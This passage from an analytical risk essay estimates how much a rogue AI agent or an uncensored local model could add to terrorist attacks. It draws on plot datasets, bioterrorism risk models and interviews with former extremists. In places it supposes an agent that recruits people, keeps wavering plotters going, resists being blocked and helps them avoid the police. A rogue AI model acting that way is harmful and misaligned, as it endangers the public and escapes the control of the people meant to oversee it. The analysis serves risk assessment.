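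The two models differ in whether the same people tend to meet every requirement. Suppose that of 100 people who start a plot, 50 would persist, 40 are competent and 20 would go undetected. If these traits are unrelated, about four people have all three, as in the chain. If instead all 20 who would go undetected are competent, and all 40 who are competent would persist, 20 people succeed. Making another 40 people competent would then add no attacks, because the police would catch all of them. Real plotters are probably somewhere in between, since a person who is careless about one thing is often careless about others. Advice that fixes only one failing adds fewer attacks when the same people tend to have all the failings.

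*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a related model to compare the biological risk from weak and powerful actors. In the model, there are many weak actors and few powerful ones. An actor has to pass every step of an attack, and the chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power. When an attack takes many steps, the most likely perpetrator is still a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls.

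In a simplified example, a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step, a weak actor has a 50% chance, and weak actors are 100 times as numerous. Over ten steps, a strong actor is about 360 times as likely to complete them all, so most successes come from strong actors. Over three steps, a strong actor is only about six times as likely to do so, and most successes come from weak actors. A helper that took over whole steps could therefore give a real chance to a large group of people who had almost none. An attacker-run agent could take over the same non-physical steps as a rogue one.

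If one step is much harder than the others, anyone with a fair chance of passing it will find the rest easy. The chance of completing every step then depends almost entirely on the hardest one, and help with the easy steps adds very little.

### People the agent brings in

The last line of the table, where the total falls back to eight, assumes that contact with the agent exposes everyone, including the 100 people who would have started without it. If it exposes only the 100 newcomers, the total is 12 attacks, eight by self-starters and four by newcomers.

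The table also assumes that newcomers have the same abilities as self-starters, which probably overstates how much the agent adds. People who needed a stranger to talk them into a plot may give up sooner and be less resourceful. If newcomers are half as likely to persist and half as likely to be competent, 100 of them add two attacks instead of eight. If they are also half as likely to go undetected, they add one.

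An agent could even reduce the number of attacks. If the self-starters also began talking to it and this halved their chance of going undetected, their eight attacks would fall to four. The newcomers would add one, making five in total instead of the eight expected without the agent. Nobody has measured these effects for an AI agent, so the example shows only that recruiting more people need not produce more attacks.

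An agent's advice adds less when people already have local models, but any person it recruits is more dangerous, because the recruit can use a local model too. In the invented chain, 100 extra starters who are as able as the rest add four attacks without local models and eight with them.

### A published estimate for biological attacks

Discussions of AI and biological weapons often assume that few or no people both know how to make such a weapon and want to use one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes this view to Karnofsky, who worries that AI could give the people who want to use one the skills to make it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further and treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one, so that a hundred times as many such people would mean a hundred times the risk.

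Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to quantify this idea for GovAI, a research organisation. He estimated the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with enough education and money by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also do so in the real world, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

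He then imagined AI systems that raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to do the laboratory work from about 1% to 11%, and that also helped with planning. The number of capable people rose about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most of the newly capable people were not biologists with doctorates, and Righetti assumed they were less likely than those biologists to attempt an attack.

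Part of the sevenfold rise came from Righetti's assumption that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their odds. He doubled the yearly rate of attempts for everyone except the biologists. Without that change, multiplying out his central estimates gives only a four- to fivefold rise. This weakens the sceptics' premise that advice does not make anyone willing. Someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance of success is more likely to begin than an equally hateful person who expects a year of work and a 1% chance. A capable adviser might therefore add attackers without persuading anyone of a cause, though a local model could do so as well as a rogue agent.

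Righetti also changed ability and willingness separately, then together. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, compared with about 2,000 before either change. Raising only their rate of attempts to one per million people a year left expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes raised them above 100,000. By these estimates, the worst combination is one technology that teaches people and another that recruits them, and uncensored local models may come to do the teaching.

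Persistence and competence are also hard to separate. Righetti judged that of those who put a month into such a project, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. In a survey he used, about 85% of the graduates' expected successes came from people who put in at least six months. Most would quit before they became competent, so an adviser that shortened the work would let more of them finish, even if it did not make them more persistent. Righetti also points out that anyone who succeeds at laboratory work is probably more capable than average at everything else, so multiplying average success rates would underestimate the overall chance of success.

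All these numbers rest heavily on judgement. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to almost 13% a year, and there has been no epidemic of this kind to check it against. The six specialists who reviewed his work gave median estimates that rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. The calculation is more useful for showing how ability and willingness interact than for estimating the size of the risk. It also concerns AI assistance in general, so it gives no reason to attribute any of the increase to rogue agents.

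### Rare attacks that could kill very many people

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) define expected harm as attempt rate × success rate × severity, because simply counting attacks would treat a stabbing and an epidemic as equal. They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise the number of attempts and the share that succeed, but they are less sure that it will raise severity, because attackers still face physical obstacles. They warn that expecting a factor to rise does not mean expecting a large rise.

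Even when the formula includes severity, an average can mislead if a few events account for most of the deaths. Righetti's starting risk of 0.15% a year amounts to one epidemic in about 670 years, but averages out to about 2,000 expected deaths a year. He used natural epidemics to estimate how many people such an epidemic might kill. Most of his sources implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cut this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The average depends heavily on how likely one thinks the largest epidemics are.

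The binding constraint can also differ between kinds of attack. Would-be attackers are probably already about as competent as they need to be for a stabbing, so a rogue agent could add attacks mainly by finding more people. They are far less competent at making biological weapons, so better advice could still help. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information might not be a major barrier even there. If they are right, the remaining room for improvement is in practical skill, which is harder to teach in writing.

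An agent that caused ten more stabbings a year would do visible harm every year. An agent that raised the yearly chance of an epidemic by a tenth of a percentage point would add 2,500 expected deaths a year, at Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, but it would cause no deaths in almost every year. The stabbings would make up nearly all of a combined count of attacks, but only a tiny share of a combined count of expected deaths, which would consist mostly of epidemic deaths that nobody can estimate well.

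## How few people are willing to kill on a large scale

In the invented chain, 1% of the people drawn to violence started a plot. The real share is probably lower, and the share who would try to kill a crowd is lower still.

Four groups are easy to confuse. Some people hold extreme views, such as wanting to replace a democracy with a white ethnostate or a caliphate. Fewer think violence is justified to achieve this. Fewer still would kill somebody themselves. The smallest group would bomb a train, which some people willing to shoot a particular enemy would not do. Nobody seems to have counted all four groups in one population, so there is only fragmentary evidence of how much smaller each group is than the one before.

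People don't always move through these stages in order. Some join a violent group for friendship or excitement and pick up its beliefs later. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko use separate pyramids for opinions and actions because a person can be near the top of one and the bottom of the other.

### From extreme views to attacks

Most people who radicalize never take part in an attack, as the terrorism researcher Bart Schuurman argues in *Restraint in Terrorist Groups and Radical Milieus*, a journal issue edited by Busher and Bjørgo (2020). He writes that for every person who committed violence for al-Qaeda, the IRA or the German neo-Nazi group National Socialist Underground, hundreds if not thousands of others with similar views, friends and backgrounds did not. That would put the share who attack below 1%, and perhaps below 0.1%, though he gives only a rough order of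 magnitude and no count.

Many of the others raise money or spread propaganda. Some mainly want an identity, or in Schuurman's phrase, to "be someone" more than to "do something". An agent's help with an attack would be of little use to such people, who already have what they wanted.

Schuurman's larger complaint is that researchers have mostly studied attackers. If nine in ten attackers had a grievance and a miserable childhood, the same might be true of nine in ten extremists who never attacked anyone, and researchers can't tell unless they study both groups. He calls this the specificity problem. An agent trying to identify the few extremists who would act would have the same problem.

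### How many people start plots

Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer, found 66 jihadist plots involving 220 people in Western countries between 2002 and 2012, according to The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2017). That is about 22 people a year in a population of roughly 700 million. *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021) gives the rate as about three new jihadist terrorists per 100 million people a year. Even among the roughly 25 million Muslims in those countries, fewer than one in a million became a terrorist in any given year.

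In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), the sociologist Charles Kurzman asked why there were so few Muslim terrorists. He estimated that fewer than 1 in 100,000 Muslims had rallied to the militants (Deseret News, *Why are there so few Muslim terrorists*). This is compatible with Sageman's 220 people, who amount to about 0.9 per 100,000 Western Muslims over the whole period, although Kurzman's estimate covers the whole world and probably a wider range of involvement. Kurzman told The Christian Century (*The missing martyrs*) that almost 200 Muslim-Americans had taken part in violent plots since September 2001, most of them aimed at targets abroad. The plots had killed 33 people in the United States, compared with about 150,000 murders there over the same period. Militants complained on their own websites that other Muslims would not join them.

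These figures count people who got as far as a plot or a movement, so they miss anyone who was willing but never had an opportunity. They also cover only jihadists, and Sageman's period ends before the rise of Islamic State. The most important gap for judging rogue AI agents is that Sageman left out stings in which an undercover agent developed the plot. His count therefore excludes people who would never start a plot alone but would join one if a stranger proposed it, and these are the people a rogue AI agent might add.

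Willing people are also hard to find because they are so rare. Sageman imagines a test that identifies every terrorist among the 25 million Western Muslims but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Police who relied on it would arrest 22 terrorists and 250,000 innocent people. No real test is nearly that good, but even a rogue agent that had one would have to contact about 11,000 people for each one who was willing. It could easily send that many messages, but any recipient could report it.

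### What held 34 extremists back

The most detailed evidence on the last step, from violence to mass killing, comes from interviews with former American white supremacists. For *Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists*, Simi, Windisch and Sporer (2016) interviewed 30 men and four women who had belonged to violent groups, including eight who had founded one. The interviews usually took three to six hours and covered each person's life from their earliest memories. The researchers then searched the transcripts for recurring themes.

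The researchers classed 30 of the 34 as violent extremists. None had committed mass-casualty violence, by which they mean attacks such as bombings and shooting rampages that could kill many people. *Why Radicalization Fails* (Simi and Windisch, 2018) later sorted the reasons into five barriers. The counts below come from the 2016 report, which groups much the same reasons under four headings. One person could give several reasons.

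| Barrier | Form it took | People, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing seen as counter-productive | The person's group condemned it | 6 |
| Preference for interpersonal violence | Fighting at close quarters seemed more honourable or more enjoyable | 11 |
| Changes in focus and availability | Drink and drugs | 12 |
| | Children, partners or work | 13 |
| Internal conflict | Hypocrisy in the movement | 8 |
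| | Fights among white supremacists | 15 |
| Moral apprehension | The person could not justify killing innocent people | 18 |

Groups that forbade mass killing feared that it would attract the police and put off potential supporters. One former member said that his group banned even talking about it and threatened to hurt any member who gave the organisation a bad name. An outside AI agent could not remove that threat. It might find a member who privately disagreed, but the group's view would already have little influence on that person.

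The street fighters thought guns and bombs were cowardly, and some enjoyed hurting people with their hands. Their friends felt the same way, so avoiding these weapons was a matter of pride as well as taste. Better information would not change that, and an AI agent with no reputation on the street seems unlikely to persuade them otherwise. Not everyone in the sample had this barrier, and the man who came closest to a mass killing had no history of violence.

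Drink, drugs and family left less time for planning. One man said methamphetamine had saved his life, because all he could think about was where the next delivery was. A rogue agent could take over some of the organising for a person who was too busy or muddled, but so could an agent the attacker ran himself. But eight people said their children held them back because they wanted to stay part of their children's lives, and help with planning would not change that.

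Internal conflict is the barrier that an outside agent seems most able to weaken. Interviewees described white supremacists fighting each other over girlfriends and status, and a movement that banned drugs while its members took them. An AI companion would not cause these problems, so someone who had lost faith in their comrades but not in the cause could carry on without them. But some of the disillusioned had lost faith in the cause too, and one called the movement a scam. The others would not need a rogue agent for company, because an extremist is already selling a chatbot with a Nazi persona.

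Moral apprehension was the most common reason. One man, whom the researchers call Keith, believed that he was supposed to carry out an attack and took a bomb into a church, but he changed his mind when he saw the people inside. His case suggests that persuading someone in advance, as an AI recruiter might try to do, may not be enough.

Of the 34 people, 21 reported more than one of the four broader barriers in the 2016 report, so an agent that removed one barrier would usually leave another in place. For the other 13, the agent would remove the only recorded barrier, though they still might not have attacked.

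The study cannot establish that these barriers caused the restraint. The interviewees had all left the movement, and the researchers found them through personal referrals. The study also had no comparison group of people who had carried out mass killings, some of whom presumably had children and drinking problems too. Moral apprehension may not deserve to be ranked first, because people may prefer, in hindsight, to credit their conscience rather than their drinking.

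### Restraint inside groups

Groups can also hold their members back. Busher and Bjørgo summarise five "internal brakes" on violence that Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin identified among jihadists, the British extreme right and the British animal liberation movement. Members may argue that more violence would backfire, that it would be wrong, or that it would not fit the kind of group they think they are. They may also come to see some of their opponents as possible allies, or worry about whether the organisation would survive.

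Some of this restraint is purely tactical. Tore Bjørgo and Jacob Ravndal found that the Nordic Resistance Movement, a neo-Nazi organisation, avoids mass killing because the movement would lose support and the authorities might ban it. Its leaders think a race war is inevitable and have no moral objection to mass murder once that war comes. In another study, most of 91 former white supremacists thought killing was wrong or ineffective, but their movement could treat it as acceptable if it counted as self-defence in a "racial holy war".

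A movement's internal brakes on violence can also fail. In the 1990s, the British National Party was trying to win elections while Combat 18, a militant group on its fringe, fought anti-fascists in the street. According to Macklin, the party's moderates were too weak to restrain the militants.

A group can restrain only people who care what its members think. Someone who plans alone with an AI has no leader to forbid the attack or friend to object to it. Rogue agents might therefore do more harm among isolated people than inside organised groups, where their advice would compete with advice from people the attacker knows. But friends can also encourage violence, so isolation does not always make people more dangerous. Holbrook studied private online conversations among British jihadist sympathisers, some of whom went on to plan attacks. They disagreed about whom it was permissible to kill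 but consistently supported mass-casualty terrorism, and he could not tell whether these disagreements prevented violence or only redirected it.

### Terrorists who want many people dead

In the 1970s, Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that terrorists want many people watching rather than many people dead. On this view, killing attracts attention, but too much of it alienates sympathisers and gives the government a reason to crush the group. For example, Kurzman told The Christian Century that more Muslims turn against violence each time al-Qaeda attacks other Muslims.

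After the religiously inspired attacks of the 1990s, and especially those of September 2001, Jenkins revised his view and accepted that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people dead as well as a lot of people watching.

His original argument still applies to terrorists who need public support, but not to people who think they answer only to God, want the world to end, or have a grudge against humanity. Researchers sometimes call people who would kill everyone if they could "omnicidal". They are the least likely to see mass killing as counterproductive, but also the least likely to have a movement behind them.

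Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, is the main exception. It had thousands of members, plenty of money and trained scientists. In 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult's leaders had decided on mass murder, but only a small circle around the man they revered knowingly worked towards it, and most members apparently knew nothing about the weapons programme.

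Others want to kill many people and can try without a cult or much technical help. Kurzman describes Mohammad Taheri-Azar, a recent graduate who drove a rented car into a crowd at the University of North Carolina in 2006, hoping to kill as many people as possible. He injured several but killed no one.

### Whether the supply of willing people is fixed

The evidence suggests that the number of people willing to kill on a large scale can change. If it could not, a rogue agent could find such people but not create more. Busher and Bjørgo cite figures showing that ten countries accounted for 87% of the world's 15,952 deaths from terrorism in 2018, and that 95% of the deaths were in countries with other violent conflicts. North America had 317 deaths from terrorism from 2002 to 2018. Deaths exaggerate the difference in willingness, because weapons are easier to get in a war zone and the police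 are weaker, but the share of people willing to kill is probably still higher in a city under bombardment than in Toronto.

Sageman argues that people turn to violence when they identify with one side of an escalating conflict. He told The Intercept that when a government attacks another country, people with ties to that country may begin to see themselves as among the victims. If he is right, the number of people willing to use violence depends heavily on events that recruiters don't control.

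The rise of Islamic State fits this explanation. In 2011, Kurzman said that al-Qaeda had been trying to recruit American Muslims for ten years without evident success. Within a few years, thousands of people from Western Europe had travelled to Syria and Iraq, many of them to join Islamic State. Joining an army abroad is different from wanting to massacre people at home, but some of those who went later took part in attacks in Europe. Islamic State was better than al-Qaeda at online propaganda, and it could also offer recruits a war and a self-declared caliphate, which a rogue agent could not.

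Nihilistic online networks are harder to explain this way, because politics plays little part in them. The best known, 764, emerged around 2021 among teenagers on chat and gaming platforms. Its members groom and blackmail children into harming themselves or producing sexual images, and gain status in the network for doing so. The FBI now uses the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for such networks. Some people linked to them have killed or planned attacks.

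In these networks, strangers draw young people into extreme cruelty without meeting them and without much ideology. That is closer to what a rogue agent might do than recruiting soldiers for a caliphate is. But most of the abuse targets one child at a time, and only a small minority of those involved are known to have moved on to planning mass killings. So the networks are stronger evidence that people can become willing to hurt someone than that they can become willing to kill many people.

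Security services in several Western countries have warned that terrorism suspects are getting younger. LBC reported that children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of referrals to Prevent, the UK government's counter-radicalisation programme, in the year to September 2025. One year's figure can't show a trend, and a referral is much weaker evidence of danger than an arrest, since it means only that somebody, often a teacher, was worried about the child.

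If more extremists are now children, the interviews with former white supremacists may overstate how much holds today's extremists back. A 14-year-old has no job or children to lose, and one who was radicalized online may never have joined a group whose leaders could restrain them. But children have less money, freedom and practical skill than adults, so a larger share of their plots would probably fail.

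The sceptics' argument can hold even if the supply of people willing to kill on a large scale changes somewhat, as long as wars, social networks and personal circumstances change it much more than persuasion by a stranger does. Islamic State's record supports that claim, but 764 gives some reason to doubt it for teenagers.

### When a handful of people is enough

A low number of plotters is less reassuring when a weapon could kill millions. Suppose one in 20 (an invented figure) of Sageman's 22 plotters a year would use such a weapon if they could, or about one person a year. If that person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic with Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths, the expected toll would be about 2,500 deaths a year.

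The rarity of willing people therefore does not show that the danger is small. But even if the danger is large, a rogue agent may not add much to it. If one such person already exists, they mostly lack the ability to make the weapon, and they can already get advice on that from an uncensored local model. A rogue agent would add more if it recruited a second such person. In the invented example, that would double the expected deaths, so even a very low success rate at recruitment could matter.

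The second person would be much harder to find than another recruit for a stabbing. An epidemic would also kill people on the attacker's own side, which rules out many who would be willing to bomb their enemies. The recruit would also need scientific ability and the commitment to finish a long technical project. If only 8% of those who put in a month last a year, as Righetti judged, the agent would need about a dozen recruits who had put in a month to have one still working after a year.

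## Why most plots fail or are abandoned

Few people start terrorist plots, and most of those who do never kill anyone. Some give up, some make mistakes, and the police arrest many before they can act. Researchers have catalogued several hundred plots that failed or were abandoned, and the reasons why give some idea of what a rogue agent could change.

### What counts as a plot

On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger tried to blow up an American airliner with a device that went off but killed nobody. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) counted this as an executed plot because the attacker went through with it, while *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) counted it as a failure because it did no serious harm. Both choices are defensible, but the first makes the success rate look higher.

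It is just as unclear when a plot begins. Dahl quotes Jenkins, the RAND analyst, as saying that terrorists talk about operations partly as fantasy. Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, claimed a role in at least 30 plots. If every such idea counted as a plot, almost all plots would be classed as failures.

Whether a plot fails also depends on the kind of attack. Strom and colleagues counted only plots meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, and 18 of their 86 plots (21%) went ahead. They left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had stopped in advance. Including 135 of them would have raised the share that went ahead to about 69%. Most plots to burn down an empty building may well succeed, even though most plots to kill people fail.

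### The main counts

Martha Crenshaw, Dahl and Margaret Wilson wrote *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) for START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. It covers both successful and unsuccessful plots. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* has the latest European figures, which come from EU member governments.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
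|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad | 1987 to October 2010 | 128 foiled, 15 failed in the attempt, 9 called off, 24 unknown |
| Strom and colleagues | 86 plots against US targets | 1999–2009 | 68 foiled, 18 executed |
| START | 121 jihadist plots in the United States | 1993–2017 | 25 at least partly successful, about 99 at least partly foiled, 16 at least partly failed |
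| Europol | 45 attacks in the EU | 2025 | 22 completed, 20 foiled, 3 failed |

START counted a plot as "foiled" if somebody intervened, and as "failed" if the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds. Some plots were both, and a few also partly succeeded, so the figures add up to more than 121.

The success rate is about 21% in both American datasets that include successes. Europol's rate looks much higher, but half of its 22 completed attacks were left-wing or anarchist, mainly against buildings and vehicles. Of the 24 jihadist attacks, nine went ahead and 15 were foiled.

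START's figures also allow a rough comparison of two shares in the invented chain, competence and going undetected. Nobody intervened in about 22 of the 121 plots (18%), and of those 22, 15 succeeded, one partly succeeded and six failed. If the 22 were typical, eliminating the plotters' own failures would have raised the number of at least partly successful plots in this group from 16 to 22, a factor of about 1.4, while eliminating every intervention could have raised the number of plots left to run their course from about 22 to 121, a factor of more than five.

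The plots that nobody stopped were probably simpler than average, since START found that interventions stopped more bombings, while more armed assaults succeeded. Many of the bombers whom the police arrested might have failed anyway. Lack of competence therefore likely limits attackers more than these figures suggest, at least for complicated attacks.

### Plots nobody hears about

Only nine of Dahl's 176 plots, about 5%, ended because the plotters called them off. Dahl adds that people rarely learn of such cases. Someone who plans an attack for a month and then loses interest usually leaves nothing for a researcher to find. If one abandoned plot in 50 became public (an invented figure), nine known cases would mean about 450 abandoned plots, more than twice the number of plots in the dataset.

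Even with good records, it can be hard to tell whether someone abandoned a plot or never had one. In 2001, a group of Yemeni-American men from near Buffalo, New York, attended an al-Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan. Four left before the course ended. Back home, the men seemed to lead normal lives. The FBI arrested them in September 2002, after one sent suspicious emails from Bahrain, where he had gone to get married. Investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack. President Bush called them an al-Qaeda cell. Dahl treats the case as a foiled plot but also writes that most of the men seem to have turned away from violence after the trip.

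### Plots the police help along

Stings raise the failure rate, because some of the plots that police foil would never have got far without a sting. Of the 61 American plots that START classes as discovered when the plotters first communicated their intent, the authorities let 12 run to the final stage. In most of these, undercover officers supplied weapons that did not work.

Most plots still fail after excluding those that might not have existed without the police. Informants were the main reason for failure in about 27 of the foiled plots. If none of these would have existed without the police, excluding them raises the share of plots with any success from 21% to about 27%. Also excluding all the plots foiled mainly by surveillance, which surely removes too many, raises it to about 42%.

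Stings also make arrest trends hard to interpret, because arrests can rise when police recruit more informants or act earlier, even if the number of plots doesn't. Cato Unbound's *An Exaggerated Threat* (2012) recounts that a jump in arrests of American Muslims in 2009 seemed to confirm that homegrown terrorism had taken root.

### One plot, several causes

In January 2006, a group of men took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop in New Jersey and asked for a copy on DVD. The employee who made it saw men firing what looked like automatic rifles and called the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group, which planned to attack the army base at Fort Dix, and watched it for 15 months. It arrested the men after two of them tried to buy machine guns from an informant.

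A researcher could attribute this failure to the public, to informants or to a sting. Dahl allows several causes per plot, while START assigns each foiled plot a primary one, so their percentages are not comparable. Accidents also make plots harder to categorize. In 1995, men planning to blow up a dozen airliners started a fire in their Manila flat, which brought the Philippine authorities to the door.

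The table sorts failures by cause and gives a judgement on each. "Backfire" means the agent would make the plot more likely to fail.

| Cause of failure | Does an uncensored local model already help? | Would a rogue agent help further? | Could a rogue agent backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or public report it | Somewhat | Hardly | Yes |
| Police find it | Somewhat | Hardly | Yes, badly |
| Technical failure | With knowledge, less with skill | A little | Yes |
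| Quarrels | A little | Perhaps | Yes |
| Loss of nerve | Only when asked | Perhaps a good deal | Yes |
| Change of circumstances | Hardly | Perhaps | Yes |

### Telling someone

Plotters often give themselves away. In 29 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue was a report of the plot itself. Members of the public, including associates of the plotters, supplied 12 of these. In another 12 cases, the plotter tried to recruit an undercover agent or informant. Three plotters asked for help online, and two threatened their targets directly. In START's data, tip-offs from the community were the main reason 14% of the foiled plots failed, and those from family were the main reason for 3%.

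Researchers call this leakage, and studies of lone attackers, such as those by the psychologist Paul Gill, have repeatedly found that many told somebody beforehand. Leakage does not always lead to an arrest. Strom and colleagues found earlier clues in seven of the 18 plots that were carried out. The father of the Christmas Day bomber had told American officials about his son's extremist views and disappearance, but the son still boarded the plane. Dahl acknowledges that because he studied only failed plots, he cannot tell how often tips and informants also turn up in plots that succeed. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) points out that few researchers have directly compared failed and successful plots.

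A local model could reduce leakage if it replaced a person. Somebody who wants advice, or just wants to talk about the plan, can turn to a model that will not call the police. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the adaptability of human guidance with the security of working alone.

That combination would matter if working alone helps as much as it appears to. START classes only 14% of its plots as the work of true lone wolves, who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with anyone they thought shared their beliefs. Of the definite and possible lone wolves, 63% had some success, compared with about 13% of everyone else, a figure calculated by subtraction. Strom and colleagues, who counted anyone planning alone, found a smaller gap, as nearly 30% of individuals and 16% of groups carried out their plots.

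Lone plotters' higher success rate partly reflects how cases are counted. A lone plotter who tells nobody and then gives up never appears in the data, while one who attacks always does. Stings also lower the success rate of everyone else, because a plotter who meets an undercover officer is no longer counted as a true lone wolf. And people acting alone tend to choose simple attacks, which are easier to complete. Even if isolation explains only some of the gap, part of a private adviser's value to an attacker is that using it doesn't require telling another person.

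A rogue agent would be less private than a local model. It would be another party to the plot, with its own record of the conversation on machines the attacker doesn't control. It might also send a message when a parent or flatmate could see the screen. Neither kind of AI can do much about people who talk about their plans because they want admiration.

### Police work

In START's data, surveillance was the main reason that 36% of foiled plots failed, and informants were the main reason for 29%. Interventions in the field accounted for another 13% and separate investigations for 4%. Some plots are discovered by chance. Dahl lists nine that failed partly because of chance encounters, such as a traffic stop, and Strom and colleagues found 12 that police uncovered while investigating other crimes.

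Sophisticated data analysis seems to have contributed less. Links between separate investigations or intelligence files triggered the full investigation in only three of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, though their sources would not include successes that were kept secret. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security* (Dahl, 2021) counted 230 unsuccessful attacks and plots in the United States since September 2001 and again credited traditional policing with stopping the vast majority.

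Some plots also fail because the plotters are careless. *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail*, by Schneier, summarises a 2007 study of eight plots against aircraft and trains. The study concluded that what happens before the attack influences the outcome most, and it listed poor security among the plotters as one of the factors that let the authorities detect a plot.

An uncensored local model could make plotters harder to find by giving them fewer reasons to look for help elsewhere. Europol describes two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives in September 2025. The authorities detected them through their internet searches. A model on their own computer might have answered some of their questions, but they could not have learned from it whether the police were already watching them.

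Saving time could also matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the police have a 20% chance of discovering a plot in any month. Shortening the plot from six months to three would then raise its chance of remaining undiscovered from about 26% to about 51%. If chatbots save as much time as GAO believes, an attacker can get most of that saving from a local model.

A rogue agent would know no more about a local police investigation than the attacker does. It might have learned from other plots what tends to attract attention, but the police and the companies whose servers it had hijacked would be trying to find it. If they seized one copy with its notes intact, they could identify people nobody had suspected, a risk that a plotter with a local model doesn't run.

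### Mistakes, and skill that comes from practice

Sixteen of START's 121 plots (13%) involved a failure by the plotters, and 15 of Dahl's 176 (9%) were attempted but failed. The European figures are similar. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists five failed attacks among 58 in 2024. Adding the three from 2025 brings the total to eight out of 103 (8%).

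Better advice could prevent some of these failures, but how many depends on what kind of knowledge the plotters lacked. The political scientist Michael Kenney distinguishes *techne*, technical knowledge that a manual can convey, from *mētis*, practical skill that comes from doing something under real conditions. For example, someone who has read how to ride a bicycle still needs practice to stay on it. Kenney argued around 2010 that the internet gave would-be terrorists plenty of technical knowledge but little practical skill.

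A reader commenting on Schneier's *How Smart are Islamic Terrorists?* (2009) compared learning to build a bomb from the internet to learning kung fu from it. Another reader mostly agreed but said that some people would not find a bomb that hard to build. The same instructions are much more useful to somebody who already has a related trade.

Language models weaken Kenney's distinction somewhat. Unlike a reader with only a manual, a learner using a model can describe what went wrong and get a likely reason, much as they could from a teacher on the telephone. But the learner still has to notice the problem and describe it accurately, and noticing problems is a large part of the skill that a novice lacks. The laboratory trial described earlier, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage, fits Kenney's view but was too small to settle the matter.

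Kempkey and colleagues apply the same idea to war zones, where they think people learn practical knowledge that openly available AI cannot pass on. Their example is Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to use drones, although the attacks had already multiplied before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues think that so far human skill has spread, rather than AI knowledge.

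Practice also makes a plot easier to discover. The Fort Dix group were gaining the kind of experience that manuals don't provide, but the video they made of it led to their discovery. An adviser that persuades a novice to practise more may therefore make an arrest more likely, even if it reduces the chance of a mistake.

A rogue agent would face the same limits as a local model. Anything it had learned from earlier attackers might help it diagnose a problem, but it would pass that experience on as written instructions, and the next attacker would still have to develop the skill. The agent might also harm the plot by passing on a bad lesson, or by encouraging a beginner to attempt something far too difficult when a simpler attack would have worked.

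A lack of practical skill is not much of an obstacle to simple attacks. Lone actors completed 12 attacks in the EU in 2025, nine of which involved a blade. Europol also reports that terrorists have used AI for preliminary research into attacks, but gives no evidence that the research made those attacks more successful.

### Quarrels

None of these datasets counts the plots that ended because the plotters quarreled. START would record some of them as failures, and others would look like plots that were abandoned or reported by a disgruntled friend. Quarrels between plotters can't explain how most of START's plots ended, because two-thirds involved one person and another 17% involved two. They may matter more among white supremacists, since many of the former members interviewed described infighting.

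If a model can do some of the planning that an accomplice would otherwise do, a plotter may need fewer accomplices and so have fewer people to quarrel with. A rogue agent in contact with the whole group could also mediate quarrels by reassuring each person privately or suggesting a compromise. But members would wonder what it was telling the others, and in a small group that already fears informers, that suspicion could easily start a quarrel.

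### Loss of nerve

Saajid Badat was supposed to set off a shoe bomb at the same time as Richard Reid, whose attempt to bring down an airliner failed. Badat backed out, and British police later arrested him. Another al-Qaeda operative, Iyman Faris, considered destroying the Brooklyn Bridge but rejected the idea.

People abandon plots for reasons that are hard to separate. Busher and Bjørgo call police action an external brake on violence and describe how militants can internalise it, coming to see an attack as too risky and changing their plans. A database that records only that a plot ended will not show whether the plotter feared prison or thought the attack was wrong.

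A rogue agent's persistence could matter more for wavering attackers than for any other problem on the list. A local model will encourage an attacker if he asks, but he can close the program. An agent he runs himself can send reminders, but he can switch that off too. He cannot switch off a rogue agent, and if he blocks it, it may find another way to reach him. It may also notice when he goes quiet and answer his doubts. Human handlers, including those of Islamic State, have tried to keep plotters going by similar means.

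The effect on attacks would be smaller than the effect on persistence. If the agent kept 100 people going for another three months when they would otherwise have quit after three, the police would find 49 of them during the extra months, at the invented discovery rate of 20% a month. Some of the other 51 would make mistakes or quit anyway. Many of these people would go to prison for plots that, without the agent's encouragement, they would have abandoned undetected.

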